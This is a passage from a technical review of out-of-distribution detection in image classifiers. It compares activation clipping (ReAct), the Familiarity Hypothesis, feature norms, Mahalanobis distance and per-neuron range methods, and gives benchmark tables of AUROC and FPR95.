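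ReAct suggests BatchNorm as one plausible cause of the uneven activations. BatchNorm's training statistics may not fit a new dataset, and the mismatch could leave some channels with very high values.

To test this, Sun, Guo and Li calculated new BatchNorm statistics from a batch of novel images and applied them to the novel data. They call this version an oracle, because a real detector would not have such a batch. The neurons' means became nearly constant, as they were on ImageNet, and detection improved:

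| Method | AUROC on iNaturalist | AUROC on Textures |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 89.95% | 85.99% |
| Energy with ReAct | 96.22% | 89.80% |
| Energy with the oracle's statistics | 99.59% | 91.43% |

But the means become flatter largely because of the calculation itself. When BatchNorm normalizes a channel using the batch's own mean and standard deviation, the result has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, whatever the batch contains. The learned scale and offset then give the channel the same mean and spread as on familiar data. The ReLU and the network's shortcut connections can still introduce some differences, but the means would become flatter even if mismatched statistics had not helped make them uneven. For example, the means for a batch of familiar photographs showing only dogs would also become flatter.

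The higher AUROC has a similar problem, because a batch of only novel images contains information that a single image does not. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) found that BatchNorm helped generative models, which estimate how probable an image is, to detect whole batches of novel images. The paper argues that when a model normalizes each batch by that batch's statistics, it no longer treats the images as independent. In the ReAct experiment, someone also had to know which images were novel to give them different statistics. A fairer test would also normalize equally narrow batches of familiar images by their own statistics.

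Networks that use GroupNorm or WeightNorm instead of BatchNorm provide better evidence because neither method uses stored statistics from the training images. GroupNorm calculates its statistics separately for each image, and WeightNorm rescales a layer's weights instead of its activations. Sun, Guo and Li still found more uneven activations on novel data in these networks. Clipping cut average FPR95 from 66.28% to 51.58% with GroupNorm and from 50.34% to 26.80% with WeightNorm. Mismatched BatchNorm statistics may contribute to high activations in ResNet-50, but the pattern and the benefit of clipping can both occur without them.

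Another possible cause is the ReLU network itself. *ReAct* cites Hein and colleagues, who showed that such networks can produce arbitrarily high activations on inputs far from the training data. This would explain high activations on images of random noise better than on photographs of unfamiliar plants, which still look like ordinary photographs.

### Comparing with an equally narrow familiar dataset

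The uneven means may also come from the narrow range of subjects in the novel datasets. The iNaturalist subset contains 110 plant species. The SUN and Places subsets have 50 categories each, mostly outdoor landscapes such as deserts, swamps and ice floes. All three are much narrower than ImageNet.

For example, suppose each neuron has a mean activation of 4 on a tenth of ImageNet's classes and 0.1 on the rest, and each class strongly activates a tenth of the neurons. Over all of ImageNet, every neuron has a mean of 0.49. Over photographs of just one of these classes, a tenth of the neurons have a mean of 4 and the others have a mean of 0.1, so the means are uneven and positively skewed even though every photograph is familiar.

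The control would be to measure the skew on a similarly narrow group of ImageNet classes. *ReAct* does not include this comparison, and neither does any known published study. The per-neuron plots therefore cannot separate the effect of novelty from the effect of a narrow dataset.

Guglielmo and Masana provide an indirect check with their sorted profile, which shows how high an image's strongest activations are, regardless of which neurons produce them. In the example above, a single familiar class would have the same sorted profile as all of ImageNet, because each image strongly activates a tenth of the neurons. A difference in the sorted profile is therefore harder to attribute to a narrow choice of subjects.

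On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the strongest activations were higher on all the novel datasets than on familiar images, and the weakest were lower. This supports ReAct's observation for that network. The pattern was reversed on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, where the strongest activations were lower on novel images, so novel images do not always produce unusually strong activations.

Familiar images can also produce extreme activations. *Filtered Batch Normalization* (2020) reports that 51 images in a validation set of 50,000 produced activations above 14 standard deviations. A detector that rejected every image with such an activation would wrongly reject only about one in a thousand of these images.

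### Later explanations of clipping

More recent work suggests that clipping can help even when novel images do not have unusually high activations. In *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked which activation values a detector should increase or reduce. They divided the range of activations into 100 intervals and measured how much the activations in each interval contributed to an image's highest logit. They then chose a multiplier for each interval to maximize the average difference between familiar and novel images, while keeping the multipliers' total size fixed.

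The best multiplier for an interval is proportional to

`average contribution on familiar images − average contribution on novel images`

For ImageNet and iNaturalist, the resulting curve resembled ReAct's, with smaller multipliers for very large activations. But Zhao and colleagues obtained nearly the same curve when they left out the novel images and made each multiplier proportional to the familiar contribution. On seven of eight novel datasets, this version's AUROC was within 0.4 points of the AUROC of the version fitted to that dataset. On the eighth, ImageNet-O, it was 59.33%, compared with 70.19% for the fitted version.

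Very large activations are rare on familiar images, so together they contribute little to the highest logit, and the formula gives them a small multiplier. A rule that reduces high activations can therefore come from familiar data alone, even if such activations are no more common on novel images.

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They look for a transformation of a single activation that makes its distribution on familiar inputs as different as possible from its distribution on novel ones. They also penalize the transformation for retaining information that does not help detect novelty. To keep the calculation manageable, they assume neurons are independent and activations on familiar inputs are normally distributed.

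Mondal and colleagues tried three distributions for novel activations: another normal distribution, a Laplace distribution with more extreme values, and one concentrated away from the mean of familiar activations. For all three, a strong penalty made the best transformation nearly flat at high values, much like clipping. With a weaker penalty, it could turn downwards, so a very high activation counted for less than a moderately high one. They also found that a stronger penalty worked better on noisier novel datasets, which suggests that clipping mainly reduces noise. In their Laplace example, familiar and novel activations have the same mean, so clipping can be useful even if novel activations are not higher on average.

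Guglielmo and Masana's detector provides the most direct test of ReAct's explanation. It adjusts an image's sorted activations to match the familiar profile. One variant only lowers activations above the profile, and another only raises those below it. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, lowering activations improved average AUROC by 2.01 points, raising them by 2.17, and doing both by 2.86.

Lowering activations did not increase the difference between the average scores, as ReAct's argument predicts. The table gives the energy score with its sign reversed, so a higher number means more familiar:

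| | Average on ImageNet | Standard deviation | Average on novel datasets | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 17.16 | 4.38 | 12.31 | 2.48 |
| High activations lowered | 16.16 | 3.29 | 11.85 | 1.96 |

The average score fell about twice as much for familiar images as for novel ones, which narrowed the gap between them from 4.85 to 4.31. But the scores also became much less spread out, so the gap grew from about 1.4 to 1.6 pooled standard deviations, which explains the better detection. Guglielmo and Masana also attribute the improvement mainly to the reduced spread.

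Their variant differs from ReAct in that its limit depends on an activation's rank within the image. But it also reduces high activations in the same kind of network, and it works without lowering the scores of novel images more than those of familiar ones. The success of clipping is therefore weak evidence that strong activations indicate novelty. They may simply make the energy score less reliable for both kinds of image.

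### Where clipping fails

Newer architectures change the picture again, since most do not have a ReLU at the penultimate layer. *AdaSCALE* (2025) says that detectors that modify activations generalize poorly across architectures. That is clearly true of some later methods that prune or rescale activations, but the results for clipping are more mixed. The table shows average AUROC, with comparisons valid only within each row because the two studies used different novel datasets:

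| Network | Trained on | Energy | Energy with ReAct | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | ImageNet | 76.76% | 84.27% | Guglielmo and Masana |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet | 59.36% | 80.85% | Guglielmo and Masana |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 72.35% | 79.12% | Guglielmo and Masana |
| Swin-B | ImageNet | 60.14% | 80.10% | Zhao and colleagues |
| MLP-Mixer-B | ImageNet | 78.42% | 77.18% | Zhao and colleagues |
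| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 90.00% | 89.31% | Guglielmo and Masana |
| DenseNet-101 | CIFAR-10 | 93.51% | 76.46% | Zhao and colleagues |

Clipping helped the two vision transformers, ViT and Swin, and the convolutional network ConvNeXt, partly because the energy score works so badly on these networks without it. In Zhao and colleagues' tests of a ViT-B/16, clipping raised the energy score's AUROC from 67.65% to 76.86%, but maximum softmax probability reached 77.40% without clipping.

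Clipping slightly reduced AUROC on MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention. It did the most harm on the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, where FPR95 rose from 31.72% to 82.00%. Zhao and colleagues used settings from the original papers, so a different limit might have avoided some of this harm. However, Guglielmo and Masana tuned the limit on separate novel data and found that clipping still slightly worsened detection on their CIFAR-10 network, where novel images had weaker peaks than familiar ones.

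Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that clipping made average results worse for all nine scores they tested, on both VGG-13 and ResNet-18 networks. They measured AUGRC, which reflects the risk of accepting inputs that the classifier gets wrong or should reject, so lower is better. Clipping helped some scores on CIFAR-100 and a version of it with broader classes. They clipped the feature map before the last max-pooling layer instead of the pooled activations, which may partly explain why their results differ from ReAct's.

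The benefit of lowering high activations also depends on the kind of novelty. In Guglielmo and Masana's ImageNet experiment, lowering them improved AUROC by 3.12 points on iNaturalist but only 0.64 on SSB-Hard, whose classes are more like the training classes. This suggests that strong activations do not mainly signal an unknown class, because the benefit would then depend less on whether the images are easy to distinguish in other ways.

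In *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognize real or imagined movements from electrical activity measured on the scalp. For each person, they left one class, such as movement of the left hand, out of training and used it as the novel class. The familiar and novel recordings therefore came from the same person and experiment, which left fewer differences between them.

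Mulder and colleagues clipped activations at the 90th percentile and tested seven detectors on three datasets. Clipping significantly improved only one of the 21 combinations after correction for multiple tests, and the gain was small. The detector in that combination models the density of familiar activations, and without clipping its median AUROC on that dataset was 48.9%, about the same as guessing. Brain recordings are noisy and most of the other detectors were also weak, so these results do not rule out a benefit in image classifiers when the novel classes closely resemble the familiar ones.

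## Looking for familiar features that stay silent

A novel input can also leave neurons less active than usual. For example, a neuron that responds to dogs' ears activates only weakly on a photograph of a bus. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) argues that detectors based on logits work mainly because of such missing responses. On this view, a low max logit means that the image lacks patterns the network learned from familiar classes, and detection doesn't require any neuron to respond to new features.

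### The Familiarity Hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer wanted to explain why max logit, one of the simplest detectors, performs as well as more elaborate ones. In ordinary tables of measurements, a new class often stands out as an outlier. In Fisher's iris data, for example, the species setosa has much shorter petals than the other two, so a model of those two would easily flag it. Similar outlier methods had worked less well on the penultimate activations of deep networks, and a well-trained classifier's max logit could match them.

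The explanation starts with neurons whose activation is positive when a pattern is present and zero when it is absent. Suppose five such neurons each feed the "dog" logit with a weight of 0.5, and a typical dog gives each an activation of 2. The dog logit is then 5. A new kind of animal that shares only three of the five patterns gets a dog logit of 3. If its other logits are no higher, the detector can flag it, even though no neuron responds to whatever makes it unlike a dog.

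The hypothesis is that logit-based detectors work *primarily* this way, so it allows for some neurons that respond to novel patterns. Testing it requires measuring how much of the drop in the logit comes from familiar features that stay inactive and how much comes from neurons that respond to novel patterns.

Dietterich and Guyer think this reliance on familiarity comes from training on data without the novel classes. They compare it to a 1970 experiment in which Blakemore and Cooper raised kittens among only vertical or only horizontal lines. The cats were later almost blind to lines in the other direction. The comparison is only suggestive, because a network can still respond to an unfamiliar object through the edges, colours and parts it shares with familiar ones.

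### Feature norms and active neurons

Some of the evidence concerns the length of the penultimate vector z, called the feature norm:

`‖z‖ = √(Σ_j z_j²)`

Dietterich and Guyer cite a network that Vaze and colleagues trained on six of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Its feature norms were much smaller on the other four classes. Tack and colleagues saw the same pattern in a ResNet-18 trained without class labels.

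A smaller norm could mean that all activations are slightly lower or that fewer neurons are strongly active. To find out which, Dietterich and Guyer trained a DenseNet on six CIFAR-10 classes and counted the activations above a threshold. Familiar images had about 10 activations above 1 on average, while novel images had about 6. They tried thresholds from 0 to about 4, and novel images had fewer activations above all but the lowest ones. A DenseNet trained on ten CIFAR-100 classes gave the same result.

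These networks learned only a few classes from small images, and the pattern does not always hold. Müller and Hein note that earlier reports of smaller norms came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time. In the networks Cruz and colleagues studied, novel images had larger norms, so their detector, PostMax, divides the max logit by the feature norm.

In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) compared PostMax with max logit on five networks trained on ImageNet and four novel datasets, choosing each threshold in advance and measuring the accuracy of the resulting decisions. PostMax did better in 19 of the 20 combinations, which would be surprising if novel images had much smaller norms in these networks. They also point out that some familiar classes have smaller norms than novel images and others have larger ones. A low norm may therefore reflect an image's class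 as much as its novelty.

Training can make this problem worse. Some methods teach the network to give smaller norms to extra images from outside the familiar classes. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this works well on small CIFAR tasks but can fail on ImageNet, where the extra classes may closely resemble familiar ones. The norms of those familiar classes then shrink too, and detection becomes worse for them. Giving the extra images their own output class avoided the problem.

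### Blurring familiar objects

Counting active neurons does not show whether the missing activity relates to the object or to the background. To find out, Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with outlines drawn around the objects. They trained a classifier on eight classes, including dogs, boats and trains, and held out seven others, including cats, cars and sofas, as novel classes. PASCAL had only 3,794 suitable images, so they added 295,434 ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object.

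They then blurred the object in each familiar image and left the background unchanged. If a neuron's activation changes, the neuron must depend at least partly on the object. The test can miss neurons that respond only to an object's outline, since the outline remains visible. For each neuron j and class k, they averaged the change over the class's images:

`OO(j, k) = average of (activation before blurring − activation after blurring)`

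They call a neuron a presence feature for that class if the result is above 0.02, and an absence feature if it is below −0.02. An absence feature becomes more active when the object disappears. A ReLU network can build one by subtracting a pattern's activation from a large constant in an earlier layer.

The effect on the class's logit also depends on the sign of the neuron's weight, which gives four types. Each neuron's weights to all classes sum to almost zero, so a positive weight raises a class's logit relative to the others.

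To apply this to a novel image, Dietterich and Guyer took the class with the highest logit. They compared each neuron's contribution to that logit, weight times activation, with its average contribution on familiar members of the class. If a neuron normally contributes 0.30 but contributes only 0.05 to this image, it lowers the logit by 0.25. Image 838 had the lowest max logit of all the novel images, and its results were:

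| Type of neuron | Activation when the object is blurred | Weight to the class | Reduction in image 838's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | falls | positive | 6.232 |
| Negative absence | rises | negative | 1.114 |
| Positive absence | rises | positive | 0.050 |
| Negative presence | falls | negative | 0.130 |

Positive presence neurons, which normally respond to the object and support the class, account for 83% of the total reduction across the four types. Negative absence neurons, which are normally quiet when the object is present, account for another 15%. Both results fit the hypothesis.

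Image 838 is an extreme case, but the pattern was similar across all 857 novel images. Positive presence neurons accounted for nearly all the variation in max logit, and detection was most accurate on images where these neurons had lost the most activity. On the hardest novel images to detect, they contributed more than they did on the average familiar image. However, the logit is a sum of contributions, so the neurons that supply most of it would probably account for most of its variation among familiar images too. The same breakdown for familiar images with low logits would be a useful comparison.

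The four types also leave out neurons whose average change lies between −0.02 and 0.02. For example, blurring a dog may not affect a neuron that responds to bicycle wheels, so that neuron would be neutral for "dog". If the network then labels a car as a dog, the wheel neuron may respond and lower the dog logit through a negative weight. None of the four sums would include this response to a feature that is present in the image. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that missing features matter, but weaker evidence that responses to unexpected features don't matter.

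### Missing peaks within a channel

Familiar features can also be missing when a neuron's pooled activation looks normal. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior* compares the mean and maximum of each channel's map before pooling. In a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, familiar images had higher peaks than Textures images with the same channel mean. According to the paper, this is because a channel responds strongly in the few places where its pattern appears, whereas a novel image may produce only weak activity across the map.

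Suppose five positions in a 7 by 7 map have a value of 9.8 and the rest are zero. The mean is 1, the same as for a map with a value of 1 everywhere, so after pooling the two are identical. The Neural Activation Prior score separates them by averaging this quantity over all channels:

`(maximum / (mean + 1))²`

The first map's score is 24 and the second's is 0.25. The method treats a low score as a sign of novelty. It usually combines its score with another detector's by raising each to a power that sets its influence, then multiplying the results.

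On a MobileNetV2 trained on ImageNet, adding this score to the energy score cut the average FPR95 from 62.39% to 34.12%. Familiar and novel images separated most clearly near the end of the network and poorly in early layers, where ReAct's clipping had also failed.

This fits the Familiarity Hypothesis, since a missing peak suggests a missing familiar pattern. But the improvement depended heavily on the novel dataset, with FPR95 falling by 46 points on Textures and only 14 on Places. Part of the gain on Textures may therefore come from its images being plain, and testing on close-ups of a familiar class would show how much.

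### Occlusion, extra classes and attacks

Dietterich and Guyer also predicted from the hypothesis that hiding a familiar object should make an image look novel. On the PASCAL images, max logit separated familiar from novel images with an AUROC of 67.1%. When they blurred the objects in the familiar images only, the AUROC fell to 54.0%.

The result shows a practical weakness, but it doesn't clearly favour their explanation. A heavily blurred object in a sharp photograph is itself unusual, so a detector that responded to new patterns might also flag it. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) raises a similar difficulty. In its experiments with a digit classifier, noisy images were easier to detect than clear characters from other alphabets. The paper attributes this to the familiar strokes that digits and letters share, but noise also contains more patterns that are new to the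 classifier.

Another prediction was that training on additional classes would improve detection by giving the network more informative features. Dietterich and Guyer chose ten familiar and ten novel classes from CIFAR-100 and used the other 80 as extra training classes. They still computed the max logit over only the ten familiar classes, and the AUROC rose from 75.7% to 88.6%.

The extra classes made many neurons more selective. With ordinary training, most neurons were active (above the 60th percentile of all activations) on 30–50% of familiar images. With the extra classes, some neurons were active on fewer than 2% and others on more than 70%. Novel images still activated fewer neurons than familiar ones. But the network also learned to score images from the 80 extra classes higher on their own labels than on the ten familiar ones. That alone could lower novel images' logits for the familiar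 classes, especially if a novel class resembles one of the 80.

Logit-based detectors should also fail when a novel object has many familiar features. In *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues call this the "familiarity trap". They trained ResNet-50 networks on bird or insect species and used the biological family tree to measure how closely novel species were related to familiar ones. For the most closely related novel birds, max logit had an AUROC of only 68.0%.

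Detection generally improved with distance but worsened for plants and fungi, the most distant group. Lang and colleagues suggest that the network has learned to respond to plants because they often appear in the background of the training photographs. If so, features can be familiar without belonging to any class the network is meant to recognize. Max logit outperformed both nearest neighbours and disagreement between several networks on every group except the most distant, where disagreement was better.

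A similar failure occurs when an image contains both a familiar and a novel object. The familiar object can produce a high logit by itself, so the detector accepts the whole image. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately.

They also predicted that an attacker could easily hide a novel image by making small changes that raise any one of its logits. Creating a false alarm should be harder, because the attacker may have to lower many logits. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2025), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, tested both attacks and found that logits were very easy to raise. But raising them on every image also made familiar images score higher, so much of the ranking survived. Lowering logits on every image did more damage. Raising them was more harmful only when the attacker knew which images were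 novel and changed just those. Since small deliberate changes can also alter a classifier's labels, these results show a weakness of familiarity scores more than they confirm how such scores normally work.

### Mahalanobis distance and vision transformers

The hypothesis also led Dietterich and Guyer to predict that max logit would beat Mahalanobis distance. Max logit scores each class separately and gives most weight to the neurons relevant to it, whereas Mahalanobis distance uses every neuron and measures deviations the same way for all classes. If networks represent novel objects poorly, deviations in irrelevant neurons should mostly add noise.

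Their results supported the prediction. On five benchmarks, all with convolutional networks, AUROCs ranged from 73.2% to 88.3% for max logit and from 45.4% to 63.5% for Mahalanobis distance. DICE, which discards all but the most influential class weights, performed nearly as well as max logit, so the detector seems to need relatively few strong positive contributions.

Later results contradict this as a general rule. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared the two detectors, alongside their own, on networks trained on ImageNet. A selection of their AUROCs follows, with the averages over all eight novel datasets:

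| Novel dataset | ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis | ViT-B/16, max logit | ResNet-50, Mahalanobis | ResNet-50, max logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | 71.3% | 64.2% | 46.9% | 72.5% |
| NINCO | 86.4% | 72.4% | 61.3% | 80.4% |
| iNaturalist | 96.0% | 85.3% | 63.3% | 91.2% |
| Textures | 89.3% | 83.7% | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 93.8% | 58.4% | 89.6% | 96.1% |
| Average of eight | 89.4% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 87.2% |

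Mahalanobis distance was better on the vision transformer even for SSB-Hard, whose classes resemble the training classes, so the reversal is not limited to images that look completely different from the training images.

The type of network does not fully explain it either, because training seems to matter too. In Müller and Hein's tests, one ResNet-50 had an average FPR95 (lower is better) of 49.5% with Mahalanobis distance and 75.8% with max logit. Another ResNet-50, trained to place images of the same class close together, had 95.5% with Mahalanobis distance and 48.4% with max logit. Some vision transformers also did better with max logit, but Mahalanobis distance had the lower FPR95 in 36 of the 44 networks.

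Feature norms could also explain the original result. Mahalanobis distance tends to make images with small norms look familiar, and Dietterich and Guyer found that novel images had smaller norms in their networks. The detector could therefore fail even if the direction of z contained useful information. Müller and Hein tested the role of the norm by rescaling the features of novel images, and found that the images were easier to detect with larger norms and harder to detect with smaller ones.

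Scaling every feature vector to length one removes this effect. In the ResNet-50 where Mahalanobis distance had failed, scaling lowered its FPR95 from 95.5% to 44.5%, slightly better than max logit. With this change, Mahalanobis distance had a lower average FPR95 than max logit in all 44 networks. It still uses every neuron and measures deviations the same way for every class, so those properties cannot explain its earlier failure.

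These results count against the prediction, but not necessarily against the central claim about max logit. A detector can work by finding missing features even if another detector works better. As a simplified example, suppose there are two neurons that vary independently, each with a variance of 1. Dogs produce an average activation of 4 in the first neuron and 0 in the second, and the dog logit uses only the first neuron, with a weight of 1.

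| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Dog logit | Mahalanobis distance from dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Familiar feature missing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Unexpected feature present | 4 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

The dog logit drops only when the familiar feature is missing, while Mahalanobis distance increases equally in both cases. A good result for Mahalanobis distance therefore cannot show which kind of change the network produced, but it does show that z can contain information about novelty that the logits lose.

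The hypothesis is also harder to define for vision transformers. They have no ReLU at the penultimate layer, so an activation of zero doesn't necessarily mean that a pattern is absent. The blurring experiment could still be done on such a network, but counting high activations would no longer measure how many familiar patterns are present.

### Information lost in the class weights

Rabinowitz and colleagues propose the attenuation hypothesis to explain what the logits miss. A class typically has small weights from many neurons that are useful for other classes. These small weights help the classifier ignore irrelevant features, but they also hide unexpected activity. In the two-neuron example, the second neuron has no weight to "dog", so its activation of 3 doesn't affect the logit.

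They illustrate this with one ImageNet class in Hiera-H, a large vision transformer. They compared 40 familiar images of the class with the novel images that the network most confidently assigned to it. The average logits were similar, at 8.96 and 8.14, but the activations before weighting looked quite different.

Their detector, COSTARR, joins z to the list of contributions `w_jk · z_j` for the predicted class. It measures the angle between this vector and the average combined vector for familiar members of the class, then multiplies the resulting similarity by a rescaled logit. The average score was 0.647 for the familiar images and 0.369 for the novel ones.

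If small weights discard a lot of useful information, a version that uses only z should clearly beat one that uses only the contributions. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested both with a measure that counts a familiar image as correct only if the system accepts it and labels it correctly. On NINCO, whose creators checked it for images of ImageNet classes, Hiera-H scored 0.809 with z and 0.807 with the contributions. ConvNeXtV2-H, a large convolutional network, scored 0.773 and 0.772.

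The difference was much larger for ResNet-50, at 0.681 and 0.365. But these versions also chose the class label by similarity, so the low figure may reflect wrong labels instead of poor detection. The comparison therefore only weakly supports the idea that the class weights hide much of the signal. Similarity to a class average also falls when familiar features are missing, so even a clear advantage for z would not prove that unexpected activity was responsible.

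### Fewer active neurons, but stronger ones

The Familiarity Hypothesis is compatible with ReAct's finding that novel images produce unusually high activations, because an image can activate fewer neurons but some of them more strongly. For example, suppose a layer has 40 neurons and the network knows four classes. Images of each class bring that class's own 10 neurons to an activation of 1 and leave the other 30 at zero. Every image in a novel dataset brings the same three neurons to 1.7 and leaves the rest at zero.

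| | Familiar images | Novel images |
|---|---|---|
| Average of each neuron over the dataset | 0.25 for all 40 | 1.7 for 3, zero for 37 |
| Active neurons per image | 10 | 3 |
| Feature norm | 3.16 | 2.94 |
| Total activation | 10 | 5.1 |
| Total activation after clipping at 1 | 10 | 3 |

In the novel dataset, average activation varies across neurons and is high for a few, as in ReAct's plots. The novel images also have smaller norms and fewer active neurons, as Dietterich and Guyer found. Clipping affects only these images, so it widens the gap in total activation between familiar and novel images from 4.9 to 7. If each class's logit is the sum of its 10 neurons' activations, clipping also lowers the highest possible logit for a novel image from 5.1 to 3, while the correct class's logit for a familiar image stays at 10. The high activations would then partly hide the missing features, and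 clipping would make novel images easier to distinguish from familiar ones.

The example may also help explain why studies disagree about feature norms. If the three neurons reached 1.9 instead of 1.7, the novel norm would be 3.29, larger than the familiar one, even though the total activation would be only 5.7 and seven fewer neurons would be active. Squaring gives large activations more weight in the norm, so a few strong responses can outweigh many missing ones. Novel images could have larger norms, as in Cruz and colleagues' work, and still lack familiar features.

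Neural Activation Prior can also be consistent with novel images having high pooled activations. A familiar pattern that produces five values of 9.8 and zeros elsewhere in a 7 by 7 map has a pooled activation of 1. A novel image that produces a value of 2 everywhere has a lower peak but a pooled activation of 2. ReAct would clip the novel image's activation, and Neural Activation Prior would treat its flat map as a sign of novelty.

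Real networks do not fully match the 40-neuron example, in which clipping affects only novel images. When Guglielmo and Masana lowered high activations, the scores of familiar images fell even more than those of novel images.

The example also conflicts directly with Dietterich and Guyer's results on the number of very high activations. In the example, familiar images have more activations above 0.5 (10 to 3), but novel images have more above 1.2 (3 to 0), so a plot of the counts would show the two lines crossing as the threshold rises. Dietterich and Guyer saw no such crossing at high thresholds. Their familiar images had more activations at every level except the lowest, so their novel images lacked familiar features but did not produce unusually strong responses.

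The disagreement may depend on the network and its training data. Dietterich and Guyer made their counts on networks trained on CIFAR images, while ReAct's main measurements came from an ImageNet network. Guglielmo and Masana's sorted profiles differ in the same way, with stronger peaks on novel images only in the ImageNet network. The combination in the example is therefore plausible for the ImageNet network, while the CIFAR results are consistent with only the absence of familiar features.

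## Scoring an input by each neuron's normal range

Novel images raise activations in some networks and lower them in others, so a detector that checks only for high values, or only for low ones, will miss some of these images. A detector can check for both if it has a reference profile for each neuron. It measures how unusual each activation is for that neuron, then combines the results into one score for the image. The methods below differ mainly in how much of the profile they keep, from the lowest and highest values to a full histogram.

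### Minimum and maximum

The simplest profile is the range between a neuron's lowest and highest activation on familiar images. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) records these ranges separately for each class, using only the training images that the network classified correctly. The ranges of all the neurons in a layer form a box, and the detector rejects an image if any activation lies outside the box of the predicted class.

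In their worked example, a layer has two neurons, and four training images of one class give activations of (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The box runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. An image with activations of (0.50, 0.40) falls outside the box because its second value is too low. The box would include an image with (0.52, 0.45), although no training image combined such a high first value with such a low second one. Because the box records only each neuron's minimum and maximum, it discards how neurons vary together and how common each value is.

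Henzinger and colleagues reduced the empty space inside the boxes by splitting each class into clusters of similar activations and giving each cluster its own box. They also tried "octagons", which add limits for every pair of neurons. On handwritten digits, boxes in four layers caught more novel classes than octagons in one layer, raised fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. The extra layers gave the boxes an advantage, so the test doesn't show that pairs of neurons are uninformative.

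Building the boxes from the familiar test images as well eliminated false alarms, as it had to, because a box never rejects an image used to define it. More usefully, the larger boxes often caught almost as many novel images as the original ones. Another remedy is to enlarge every box by a fixed proportion. With five known and five novel digits, 9% was enough to remove all false alarms.

Boxes are harder to use in large layers. If a neuron has 1,200 recorded activations, a new image from a familiar class has a 1 in 1,201 chance of exceeding all of them. ResNet-50 has 2,048 penultimate neurons and about 1,200 training images per class. If the neurons were independent, about 82% of new images from familiar classes would exceed the recorded maximum of at least one neuron. Correlations between neurons would lower this figure, but a single unusual neuron is still a weak reason to reject an image.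 Henzinger and colleagues' networks had only 40 or 84 neurons in their last hidden layers.

### On/off patterns

In *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022) keep less information about each neuron but more about which neurons are active together. They take the maximum of each channel's map and record a 1 if it exceeds a threshold, set at a percentile of the layer's values, and a 0 otherwise. Their detector stores the pattern for every training image. It scores a new image by the Hamming distance (the number of positions that differ) between its pattern and the closest stored one.

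For example, the pattern 11010 differs from 11000 in one position and from 00111 in four. If those are the only stored patterns, the score is 1. The pattern does not record the strength of a response, so an activation just above the threshold counts the same as one ten times higher. The detector compares whole patterns instead of scoring each neuron separately, which makes it a nearest-neighbour method on binary patterns.

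Olber and colleagues ran 308 experiments, each combining three datasets: one of familiar images, one of novel images for choosing the settings, and another of novel images for the test. On a VGG-16 network, their method averaged an AUROC of 91.37%, compared with 88.36% for Mahalanobis distance, the next best method. On a ResNet-50, it averaged 85.67%, almost the same as ODIN's 85.61%. ODIN adjusts the softmax and slightly alters the image before measuring confidence.

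The averages combine very different results. When the familiar dataset was Tiny ImageNet, on-off patterns on the VGG-16 reached 92.89% and Mahalanobis distance 84.34%. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset, Mahalanobis distance did better, at 88.72% compared with 83.59% for on-off patterns. Olber and colleagues also used test accuracy to compare ways of combining layers, and reported the best configurations for each network. A second configuration on the ResNet-50 scored 85.27%, below ODIN, so the lead of on-off patterns on that network could easily come from the choice of configuration.

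### Extreme values

Another way to simplify a layer is to record only which neurons have the highest activations, not their values, as Schultheiss, Käding and colleagues (2017) did in *Finding the Unknown*. An image looks novel if its most active neurons are not those typical of any known class.

They tested the method on features from a network trained to recognize scenes. With ten known and ten novel classes, using only which neurons were in the strongest 10% of one layer gave an average AUROC of 71.72%. Measuring the distance to the nearest class average gave 71.70%, so discarding the activation values neither helped nor hurt. With 500 known and 500 novel classes, the method's AUROC fell to 54.56%, close to guessing.

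The features may be part of the problem, since the test included objects such as spatulas, which a scene classifier has no label for. Schultheiss and colleagues also point to variation within classes. For example, a photograph of a spatula in someone's hand got a high novelty score, although spatulas were a known class and other photographs showed them alone.

*XOOD* (Berglind, Das and colleagues, 2022) does the opposite, keeping the extreme values without recording which neurons produced them. Before each activation function, it records the highest and lowest values in the entire layer. A network with 20 such layers therefore gives 40 numbers per image. One version of the detector, XOOD-M, computes a Mahalanobis distance from these numbers, with an added constant that reduces the influence of correlations.

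On familiar images, the distribution of each layer's maximum activation had a single peak. In a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, the maximums for novel images could fall above or below that peak, depending on the dataset. A detector that flagged only unusually high activations would have missed some of these shifts.

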